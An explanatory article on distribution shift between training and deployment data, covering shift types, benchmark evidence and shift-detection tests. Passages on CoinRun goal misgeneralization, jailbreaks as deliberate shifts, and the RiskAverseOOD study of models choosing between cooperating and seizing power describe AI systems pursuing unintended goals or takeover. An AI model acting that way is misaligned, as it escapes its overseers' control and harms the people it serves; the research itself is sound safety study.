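# How AI systems should handle distribution shift between training and deployment

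## What distribution shift is

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it encounters in deployment. Some shift is almost unavoidable, because systems such as photo classifiers and chatbots learn from past examples and are then used on cases that did not exist, or that nobody had collected, at the time of training. Whether the learned behaviour still works depends on how closely the new cases resemble the training examples.

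### Training, testing and deployment

The simplest setting is supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each pairing an input x (such as a photograph) with a correct output, or label, y (such as "dog"). The model is a function f with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until f(x) matches y on most of the examples. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss equals the error rate.

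A low error on the training examples shows little, because a model can memorise them. So developers keep some examples out of training and count the model's errors on those, which is called a held-out test. If the score is good enough, they deploy the model on inputs for which nobody has the answers yet.

Something has to connect the score with what happens next. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out the connection. The test yields the empirical error, the average loss over the n held-out examples:

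(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The developer wants to know the expected error, E[ℓ(f(x), y)], which is the average error over the whole population from which the examples came. The empirical error is a sound estimate of it if nobody used the test examples to build the model, there are enough of them, and they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The i.i.d. assumption is that every example, past or future, comes from one fixed probability distribution, and that no example affects which others turn up. Rolls of a single die satisfy this assumption, but successive frames of a video do not, since each looks much like the one before.

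Where the conditions hold, a test is remarkably good value. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the standard bound from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent, bounded quantities. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ held-out error + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 test images and a δ of 5%, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, regardless of how the model works internally. The expected error on the bound's left-hand side is an average over the distribution that supplied the test examples, so the bound doesn't apply to any other population. The test examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples. A test on one hospital's X-rays, for example, gives an error rate only for that hospital's X-rays. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and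 Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often extend the i.i.d. assumption to data from actual operation, which is called the closed-world assumption.

Nickel (2024) argues in *No Free Delivery Service* that developers infer a model's error in use from a held-out test rather than measuring it. The inference is sound when the developer controls the sampling and can draw test examples at random from the population the model will serve. Nobody does that for large language models, whose data come from whatever people happened to publish on the internet, or for recommender systems, whose records mostly cover items that earlier recommendations showed users. Nickel illustrates the problem with MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. He compares 100 models of limited complexity that all match the observed ratings almost exactly but disagree widely about the ratings no user gave. Depending on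 the pair, two models differ by 23% to 49% of the full range on half of those missing ratings. All 100 would pass any test built from the observed ratings. Nickel also proves an impossibility theorem, which treats every world compatible with the data and a cap on complexity as equally likely. Readers who find many of those worlds far-fetched may discount the theorem, but the MovieLens result shows without it that models can pass the same test and still disagree widely on cases the test doesn't cover.

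### How the two distributions can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between a system's training distribution and its deployment distribution. These are the probabilities with which different inputs and correct outputs occur in the data the system learned from and in the data it processes in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, defines distribution shift as the failure of the assumption that training and deployment data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

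One can split the probability of an input together with its label in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Lowercase p denotes probabilities under P, and q denotes those under Q. Here p(x) is the frequency of input x, p(y) is the frequency of label y, p(y|x) is the probability that y is the right label for input x, and p(x|y) is the probability of input x among cases with label y. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes between P and Q and which stays the same.

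In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, p(x) ≠ q(x), but the correct output for each input stays the same, p(y|x) = q(y|x). ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, where a drawing of a cat should still be labeled "cat".

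In label shift, the frequency of each correct output changes, p(y) ≠ q(y), while the distribution of inputs for each output stays the same, p(x|y) = q(x|y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more people have the disease but it produces the same symptoms. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people with pneumonia and 5% of people without it have both a fever and a cough. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with both symptoms has about a 14% chance of having it. If 10% of patients have it, the chance is 64%. The probability of pneumonia given the symptoms, p(y|x), has therefore changed too, but only because p(y) did, and a model that still uses the 1% rate will miss cases.

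In concept shift, the correct output for a given input changes, so p(y|x) ≠ q(y|x). In the simplest case, p(x) stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the examples of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, and diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which psychiatrists revise. Language models encounter concept shift as facts change over time. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* suggests that a model whose training ended before 2023, when asked which team Messi plays for, may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami.

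The vocabulary took time to settle. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a standard that Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed in 2012, with "dataset shift" as the name for every kind of change, and label shift still goes by "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as well. More than words hangs on telling the kinds apart, because the remedies differ, and looking at the data is often not enough. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) remarks that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. People have to bring in what they know about causes. The advice in Dive into Deep Learning is to assume covariate shift where the input causes the output, and label shift where the output causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. (If every input has only one possible label,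 both assumptions can hold at once.)

Concept shift can be even harder to see. In an example from the same textbook, from tomorrow every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. The incoming pictures look the same as before, so inspecting them cannot reveal that a classifier that was always right is now always wrong. Any guarantee about Q therefore requires some assumption about how Q relates to P.

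Distribution shift mostly has ordinary causes. Examples from Hodge and colleagues include a camera that begins to blur and a car designed for American roads that is driven in Britain. Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a lender whose model has learned to associate Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts making decisions based on footwear, applicants buy Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict who will repay.

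### A classifier by day and by night

A vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night is, for Hodge and colleagues, a typical covariate shift, and a few invented numbers show the mechanism. Suppose that an image classifier errs on 2% of day images and on 20% of night images, and that the training data are 90% day and 10% night. A large held-out test from the same source will put its error at about

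0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

The classifier now goes into a camera that runs round the clock, where half the images are night images:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

The error rate has nearly tripled, from 3.8% to 11%, because the mix of images has changed. The model is the same, and so is its accuracy on each kind of image. With 10,000 test images, the Hoeffding margin was 1.4 points, so the developer could be confident that the error on P was below about 5.2%, and would have been right. More test images from the same source would have narrowed the margin around 3.8% but would not have helped the developer predict the 11% error rate.

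If a fraction s of the images in use are night images, the error rate is 2% + s × 18%, so each additional ten percentage points of night images adds 1.8 percentage points of error. A shift toward daylight images lowers the error rate, which would be 2% for a camera used only in daylight.

A developer who had counted the errors separately for day and night could have predicted the 11%, or reweighted the training examples towards night. This works only if someone thinks to split the images by time of day, and if the night images in deployment resemble those in the training data closely enough for the 20% to still hold.

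### Inputs that training could not contain

Suppose instead that the training data had contained no night images. The error on the held-out test would have been 2%. The error on night images, e, could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the error of the round-the-clock camera, 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × e, could be anything from 1% to 51%. No number of extra day images would narrow that range.

This problem is called a mismatch of support. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur under it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the exact definition, under which an input x belongs to the support of P if every open region around x, however small, has a probability above zero. If P contains only daytime scenes, a night scene lies outside its support.

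Chen and Xia show that when Q puts probability on inputs outside the support of P, the average of P's own p(y|x) over those inputs is arbitrary. In the simplest case, this follows from the definition of conditional probability, p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x), which becomes 0/0 where p(x) is zero, so any value is consistent with P. Enough further data from P would eventually reveal the right output for inputs inside the support, but never for inputs outside it. To get those inputs right, a model must rely on an assumption, such as that similar inputs have similar outputs, or on luck. The usual correction also fails there because, as Dive into Deep Learning points out, an input that can occur in deployment but had no chance of occurring in training would need an infinite weight.

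In practice, the line is rarely this clear, because a finite set of examples does not show exactly where its support ends, and almost no photograph recurs pixel for pixel. Engineers therefore use the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) input" more loosely, for an input of a kind that was absent from the training data or very rare in it. Hodge and colleagues give examples of both from traffic signs. Chinese signs would be absent from the training data of a car built for the European market. A rare European sign may appear in a few training images, but too few for the model to learn it, so the car may fail on it too.

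### The coffee robot

When a classifier mislabels a night image, the image still has a correct label, which a person could often supply at a glance. When a system acts in the world, its training data may not show what its owner wants. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface that held only mugs and ingredients. In deployment, there is also a vase on the surface. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data is compatible with all three. A robot that would knock the vase over and a robot that would reach around it behave identically on every training run, so they earn identical scores. A held-out test on the same surface without a vase could not distinguish them either.

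Adding vases to the training data would handle vases, as Plaut grants, but not the next object that nobody thought of, and situations keep arising that were not even possible when training ended. A robot with a large language model inside it would have been trained on a great deal of text about vases, including text about how people react when one breaks. Such broad training data enlarge the support of P and settle many, but not all, of the cases that would have been open for a robot trained only on coffee tasks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* holds that even the largest models remain bounded by their training data, and since most developers do not publish those data, outsiders can seldom check where the limits are.

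Not every failure in deployment is due to distribution shift. The classifier's 2% error rate by day was there from the start, so shift doesn't explain it. Plaut also excludes harms that come from interactions among several agents that are each safe on their own.

The robot still has to do something about the vase, and the camera still has to do something after dark. The easiest policy is to act as though Q equals P unless there is specific evidence against it. A model in effect follows this policy, called here the default of trust, whenever nobody has built in an alternative. Whether the policy is sensible depends on how often trained behaviour carries over to new data, and on whether the system or its operators can tell when it hasn't. They also need to know what to do instead when they can tell, and what the system should assume when they can't, given how much harm a mistake in either direction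 would do.

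## How well trained behaviour carries over to new data

To test whether a model's performance carries over to new data, researchers score it once on held-out examples from its training distribution and once on examples from another place, time or collector. If the two scores are close, assuming that the distributions were the same would have done little harm. Researchers tend to pick shifts that they expect to matter, so the comparisons aren't a random sample of deployments. They are better evidence of how widely results can vary than of how often each result occurs.

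### The same photographs, collected again

Models can lose accuracy even under a very mild shift, such as when a test set is collected a second time. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They drew candidates from the original sources, which for ImageNet meant photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years, and gave annotators the original instructions. They kept 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then tested models from a decade of research on both the old and new sets. Every model did worse on the new sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

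Chance could not explain this, since the sampling error with 10,000 images is about one point. A likelier suspect was a decade of tuning against the same test images. If that were the cause, the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most, but they tended to lose the least. The fitted lines were

CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

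Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates from their pool, accuracies matched the original ones almost exactly. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) supports this explanation for shifted image sets in general. It found that these sets contain more easily confused images, on which error rates are higher anyway. The round-the-clock camera also lost accuracy because the mix of easy and hard cases changed.

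Later work has found a considerably smaller ImageNet drop. Recht and colleagues had matched the old and new test sets on how often annotators confirmed an image's label. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured those frequencies again and corrected a statistical bias in the matching, which left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) found that the scoring also contributed. The standard score accepts only one label per image, but about 48% of the new images have more than one valid label (a photograph may show both a desk and a lamp), compared with about 16% of the old ones. Across 315 models, the drop was 6 to 14 points by the standard score and 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted. It was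 0 to 6 points on a measure that checks for all the valid labels and groups images by how many they have, giving each group equal weight.

The two corrections may overlap, so one cannot subtract both from the original drop, and Anzaku and colleagues still find a difference that the number of labels doesn't explain. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) cites an estimate that around 20% of ImageNet's labels have issues, so the old set is an imperfect baseline too. Even so, for a careful re-collection, the default assumption that performance carries over was probably wrong by a few points rather than by eleven or more.

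### Accuracy on the line

The straight lines also appeared beyond the two image collections. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on data from P, varying the architecture, the amount of data and the length of training. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from P against its accuracy on data from some Q. The study covered more than 3,000 models. Both axes used the probit transform, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which makes a step from 98% to 99% longer on the plot than a step from 50% to 51%.

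On these axes, the models fell close to a line. R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models on the re-collected ImageNet and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, it was 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet, but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch. Across several of the shifts, changing a model's size or training it for longer moved it along the line.

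This correlation helps a developer choose between two models, since the one with the better held-out score will probably do better on Q too. But trusting a model on Q by default requires its accuracy there to be nearly equal to its held-out accuracy, and an R² of 0.996 is compatible with an eleven-point drop for every model. Without labelled examples from Q, the developer doesn't know what accuracy on Q a given held-out score predicts.

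Sometimes accuracy on the original data is only weakly correlated with accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues also tested models that decide whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour, using slides from a hospital not in the training data. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Prior training on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation, but strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) narrowed the range.

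### Hospitals, cameras and regions

The tissue slides, the satellite images and the wildlife photographs all come from a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) presented in *WILDS*. It has ten datasets from real applications, each divided into domains such as hospitals, cameras or countries. The training distribution is a mixture of domains,

P = Σ q(d) · P(d)

where P(d) is the distribution within domain d and q(d) is that domain's share. Deployment changes the shares. In some datasets the test domains had a share of zero in training; in others the domains are the same but the proportions differ, and the score that counts is the one for the worst-served group. One of their examples is a land-use classifier with 55.3% accuracy on satellite images of the Americas and 32.8% on images of Africa, for which there were far fewer training examples.

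Standard training left a substantial performance gap between P and Q on all ten datasets. But Koh and colleagues chose the datasets because they had such gaps, so the result doesn't show how common the gaps are. They also looked at shifts that caused no appreciable drop, and list five datasets with such shifts in an appendix. These include object recognition for driving in different places and sentiment classification of Yelp reviews by different users and from different times. A fair count of how often a model can be trusted on new data would have to include these cases, and nobody has made one.

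In the best-known medical case, from 2018, Zech and colleagues studied neural networks trained to detect pneumonia from one hospital's chest X-rays. As Plaut recounts, the networks did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on held-out X-rays from the original hospital.

The strongest challenge to accuracy on the line has since come from chest X-rays. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 1,800 models trained on four collections of X-rays to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, and tested them on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across the whole fifth collection, the models' accuracy on the new data had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on the original data, about what Miller and colleagues would have predicted. The researchers then used a search algorithm to find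 a subset of the new images on which the correlation was as low as possible. On the resulting subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the collection, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the original data tended to do worse. Patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining of the lungs) were among those for whom the better models did worse.

A search for subsets that invert the correlation will find some, so the controls matter. One set of models guided the search and a separate set supplied the final correlation. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the algorithm hadn't simply collected the hard or mislabelled cases. The inverted subset was about half of the test set for classifying online comments as toxic or not, but only 6% for recognising objects in sketches. A hospital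 whose patients resemble the inverted subset could choose the model with the best held-out score and get one that does worse on its patients than another would. The better models may still have high accuracy on the 55,000 images, since the correlation reflects how the models rank and not how accurate they are.

When a model that is more accurate on P does worse on Q, the usual explanation is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps to predict labels in P but fails in Q. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that mislabelled data together with irrelevant input features can be enough to turn the line's slope negative. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) had already reported inverse relations in real-world data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy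 on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious patterns, and show that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show the line, so they conclude that those benchmarks don't contain the shifts they were built to test.

Even if the mathematics is correct, it doesn't show which kind of shift deployment will bring. If most real shifts resemble the benchmarks, the line is a fair guide and the criticism concerns what the benchmarks are for. If real shifts often break a pattern that held in training, as when a pandemic changes who comes to hospital, the benchmarks have been too easy. No survey of deployments settles this, and the answer probably differs between fields.

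### Language models and very broad training

There is less evidence for language models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested whether models that do well on one shifted test also do well on others. It examined models including OLMo2 on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using one of two standard datasets as the original task and seven other test sets as the shifts. The comparison removed whatever accuracy on the original task could predict, so that general ability alone would not explain the result. For OLMo2, no clear pattern remained. This is compatible with accuracy on the line, which concerns the part that was removed. But it weakens the common inference that a language model that does well on one kind of unfamiliar input will also do well on other kinds.

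Attackers also cause some shifts deliberately. Developers train most language models to refuse requests that could help someone do harm, and Plaut counts a jailbreak, an input crafted to get around the refusal, as a distribution shift. A model's past refusals are a poor guide to how it will respond to jailbreaks, because people keep searching until they find one that works.

Broader training data can make a model more robust. Plaut cites Kärkkäinen and Joo (2021), who found that the same face classification architecture performed better overall, and more evenly across racial groups, when trained on a racially balanced dataset instead of one with mostly Caucasian faces. Adding more data has a less consistent effect. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet changed the linear relationship between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on the new one for wildlife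 camera images, but not for satellite images.

Making a dataset larger does not by itself remove a misleading pattern. If nearly all the cows in a collection of pictures stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand, a model can learn to recognize the ground instead of the animal, and more pictures of the same sort would not correct this. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, which uses this example, Salaudeen questions the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

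Large vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together, fail differently on out-of-distribution images than on hard but ordinary photographs. *OODBench* (2026) compared their failure patterns on the two kinds of image. In a thousand resampled sets of hard photographs, every set's failure pattern correlated above 0.9 with the baseline for such photographs. The correlation for the out-of-distribution images was −0.65. The results on the re-collected ImageNet were consistent with the new images being harder in the same way as familiar ones, but the *OODBench* results are not.

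Very broad training also makes it harder to say what counts as new. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) documents this problem in the standard test of document classification, RVL-CDIP, which has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letter, invoice and résumé. All the pages come from an archive that American tobacco companies had to release in litigation. Of 34 papers that report results on RVL-CDIP, 22 describe models that were also pretrained on that archive or on something derived from it, and 29 don't test classification on any documents from outside it. The scores mostly measure performance on one industry's paper files from about the 1950s to 2006, though a reader may take them as a measure of document classification in general. When a developer keeps the training data private, broad training may both reduce the shift and make the remaining shift hard to see.

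### Lost competence and misdirected competence

Besides giving wrong answers, an agent (a system that takes actions over many steps) can fail by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. The standard demonstration comes from Langosco and colleagues (2022), and Plaut describes it in detail. It uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character should run through a level, jumping over walls and gaps and avoiding enemies, to collect a coin.

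1. In training, every level has its coin at the far right end. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a reward for success.
2. By the end of training it collects the coin about 95% of the time, and an observer would say that it had learned to get the coin.
3. The experimenters then place the coin at a random position in each level and change nothing else.
4. The agent runs past the coin, or jumps over it, and carries on to the right-hand wall. It still clears the gaps and avoids the enemies.

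In every CoinRun training level, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand wall" led to the same actions and earned the same reward, so training could not favour the intended goal. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent on new data but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. CoinRun's data left the whole task ambiguous, while the coffee robot's data left open only whether breaking a vase mattered.

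A tumour classifier at 50% accuracy produces only noise, while the CoinRun agent still acts competently but pursues a goal nobody asked for. Both would do badly on a test with the new data, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that stumbles in an unfamiliar level and gets little done. The wrong goal is harmless in CoinRun, as Plaut notes, but the same failure would be serious where the goal was harmful. The changed level also looks almost like the old one, with only a small yellow object moved, and several standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better there than asking for help at random.

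The word "goal" is somewhat risky here because, as Plaut points out, nobody can observe an agent's true internal goal, and the concept may not even be coherent. He prefers to ask whether good behaviour in one situation carries over to others, which can be tested. On that reading, the CoinRun agent's habit of heading right survived the shift, but its habit of collecting coins, if it ever had one, did not. Talk of goals is still useful for prediction, since someone who knows that the agent heads for the wall can say what it will do in a level they have never seen.

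### When nobody can train on the real situation

The experimenters could have fixed the CoinRun agent by training it on levels with the coin in different places, but some situations cannot be reproduced in training. In 2026, Thornley and MacAskill proposed training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources as a failsafe. Such a system would prefer a likely small gain to an unlikely enormous one, so if its goals turned out to be bad, it might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on seizing power. But developers cannot give it a real chance to seize power during training, and a sufficiently capable system might recognise a fake one. They would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to larger ones.

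RiskAverseOOD, a 2026 benchmark, is a toy version of this problem. Language models learn from written choices between gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then face choices in which the prizes are many orders of magnitude larger than the world economy, so the prompt explains that the figures stand for resources. One option corresponds to cooperating for a probable modest gain, the other to rebelling for an improbable vast one. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the cooperative option about 2% of the time. After low-stakes training, the rate depended on the method:

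| Method | Cooperative choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No low-stakes training | about 2% |
| Activation steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs) | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |

Other models gave similar results, and the caution partly carried over to gambles over computing time and lives saved. The largest prizes are 98 orders of magnitude above $100, and a rise from 2% to 70% over that distance is meaningful, but a 70% rate is a weak failsafe. A system with that rate would cooperate in all of five independent choices only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The models were also answering questions about imaginary prizes and had nothing to gain from either answer. Having something to gain would be a further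 shift, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether a system would choose the same way after it.

### What predicts the size of the loss

How large a shift looks to a person poorly predicts how much a model's performance will drop. Models lost a few points on a second batch of Flickr photographs once the scoring was fair, while some tumour classifiers lost all their skill on data from one more hospital. The features a model relies on are a better predictor. Larson and Leach tested classifiers trained on the tobacco archive with documents from other sources. Models that used only the image of the page lost 16 to 28 points, while text-only models lost 3 to 4. An invoice from another company may look quite different, but it will still contain words typical of invoices.

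The same audit found that lawyers' identification codes, which appear on 92% of the pages, give classifiers a shortcut. A classifier that received only features of those codes sorted the documents into the 16 categories with 69% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. A leading model lost 11 points when Larson and Leach removed the codes. Part of any drop on outside documents may come from an inflated starting score, because about 10.5% of the archive's labels are wrong and 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. A developer who sees a 98% held-out score on such data should expect a larger loss on outside documents than the score suggests.

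*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested 50 classifiers of radar images to see whether those that placed a larger share of new inputs close to training examples in their internal representations were also more accurate. The correlation was significant for only one of the datasets, where it was modest, between 0.30 and 0.36. Because the paper compared models with each other, it does not show whether closeness to training examples can identify the individual inputs on which one model will fail.

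A small loss in performance is most likely when the new data come from the same process as the old, or when the shift only changes the proportions of cases that the model already handles about equally well. A large loss is most likely when two things always occurred together in training but don't in use, such as the stamp and the type of document, or the wall and the coin. Developers can look for some of these pairs in advance by hiding the intended cue and seeing how well a model scores without it, as Larson and Leach did with the codes. This method finds only the pairs that someone thinks to test, and few people would have thought to test the wall before the coin was moved.

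## Detecting a change in the incoming data

Operators can compare the inputs a model receives in use with its training inputs, even if nobody has predicted what might change. The comparison needs no labels, which often arrive late or never. It uses many inputs at once, so it can reveal a change in the mix that scoring each input for unfamiliarity would miss because every input looks ordinary on its own. For example, one more night image is not unusual for a camera system trained on thousands of them, but if the share of night images doubles, the operator may need to act.

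### Two-sample tests

Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test. For the round-the-clock camera, whose training images were 10% night images, it works like this:

1. The operator sets aside a reference sample from P, made up of images the model did not train on.
2. The operator collects a new sample of images from the camera in use.
3. A formula turns the two samples into a single distance, which is small when they are alike.
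4. The operator compares the distance with a threshold. To set it, a program pools the two samples, splits the pool at random into groups of the original sizes and measures the distance between the groups, perhaps a thousand times. Random groups differ only by chance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the operator declares a shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The distance can be very simple if the operator knows what to look for. Suppose a light meter sorts the images into day and night. If night images still make up 10% of the total, there should be about 20 in a batch of 200 new images, with a standard error of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2. If their share has risen to 20%, there will be about 40, which is 4.7 standard errors more than expected and hard to miss.

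A rise from 10% to 11% is much harder to find. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to catch it 80% of the time, the operator needs about

n ≈ [ (1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.11 × 0.89)) / 0.01 ]² ≈ 7,200

images, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Missing so small a rise would do little harm, since it takes the camera's error rate from 3.8% to just under 4%.

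Usually nobody knows which feature to count. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance that compares the inputs as wholes:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(x, z)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, z and z′ are independent draws from Q, and the kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. The formula adds the average similarity within the old data to the average similarity within the new data, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new. The result is zero if P and Q are the same. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), it is zero only if they are the same.

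The arithmetic is easier to follow with a cruder kernel, where k is 1 if both images come from the same part of the day and 0 otherwise. If the night share is 10% under P, two images from P match with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. If it is 20% under Q, two images from Q match with probability 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.74, so MMD² = 0.82 + 0.68 − 1.48 = 0.02. If the night share under Q is instead 11%, MMD² is 0.0002, a hundred times smaller.

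Another variant trains a classifier to tell old data from new. The operator labels every reference image "old" and every incoming one "new", trains on half of the images and tests on the rest. With equal numbers of each and no shift, the classifier's accuracy will be about 50%. If the night share has doubled to 20% and nothing else has changed, the best possible rule is to call night images new and day images old, which is right 55% of the time. On 200 test images, that is only 1.4 standard errors above chance, and matching the simple count's 4.7 standard errors would take about 2,200. The classifier needs more images because the operator doesn't specify what to look for, but this also means it can find changes nobody thought of. The images it most confidently labels new help show what those changes are.

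The choice of distance affects how many images a test needs to detect a shift. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) ran eight off-the-shelf tests on aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection and gave the tests batches of 16, 32 or 64 images from another, on which one classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. One test flagged most batches of 16, while another missed most small batches and needed larger ones. Larger batches generally made detection more likely, but they take longer to fill, which delays the alarm. The changes were abrupt because every image in a batch came from the new collection, and a gradual change would take longer to find.

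### Monitoring a stream

The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single test. An operator who runs an independent test every day has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks and a 99% chance within 90 days. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a trap because any such test, repeated for long enough, will raise an alarm about a stable model.

Sequential monitoring avoids the trap by treating evidence of a shift as a gambler's winnings. As Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe the method, the gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each input before it arrives, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. For the camera, one such bet multiplies the stake by 2 for a night image and by 8/9 for a day image. If the night share is still 10%, the average multiplier is

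0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

so the gambler has no reason to expect a profit. A stake that evolves through fair bets like these is a test martingale. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, states that the probability of such a stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An operator who raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system, and can look at the stake after every image.

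If the night share is 20% from the start, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9) ≈ 0.044 per image, so it reaches ln 20 ≈ 3.0 after about 67 images. To cut the risk of a false alarm to 0.1%, the operator must wait until the stake reaches 1,000, which takes about 156 images.

Late shifts take longer to detect. While the night share is still 10%, the same bet loses an average of 0.037 per image on the logarithmic scale. If the shift comes after 1,000 images, the gambler needs about 900 more to win back the losses and reach 20. Liu and colleagues divide the starting stake among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so that one starts just after the shift with no losses to win back. For a shift after t₀ inputs, dividing the stake lowers the logarithm of the gamblers' combined money by about ln t₀, plus smaller terms. With the camera's numbers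 and the right bet, the delay would be roughly 220 images instead of 900. Liu and colleagues also prove that no method with the same lifetime guarantee can avoid a delay that grows with ln t₀. In tests on artificially corrupted photographs and simulated data, when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs, their monitor detected it two to five times faster than earlier monitors did.

Classical methods guarantee only a minimum average time until a false alarm, and one will eventually occur. That may be good enough for an operator who can investigate one false alarm a year, and it avoids a delay in detecting changes that grows with the system's age.

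The camera was an easy case because it had a light meter. More often, the monitor ranks a score for each new input, such as the classifier's confidence, among earlier scores and bets on unusually high or low ranks. If the earlier scores include everything received so far, inputs from after the shift make later ones look normal. Liu and colleagues therefore use a fixed reference set, as does *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026). But a finite reference set never matches P exactly, and the monitor could profit from the mismatch even without a shift. Following earlier work, Liu and colleagues prevent this by applying a penalty to every bet, but the monitor may then never detect a small enough shift. The rank martingale instead bases its odds on the exact probability of the next rank, given the ranks so far.

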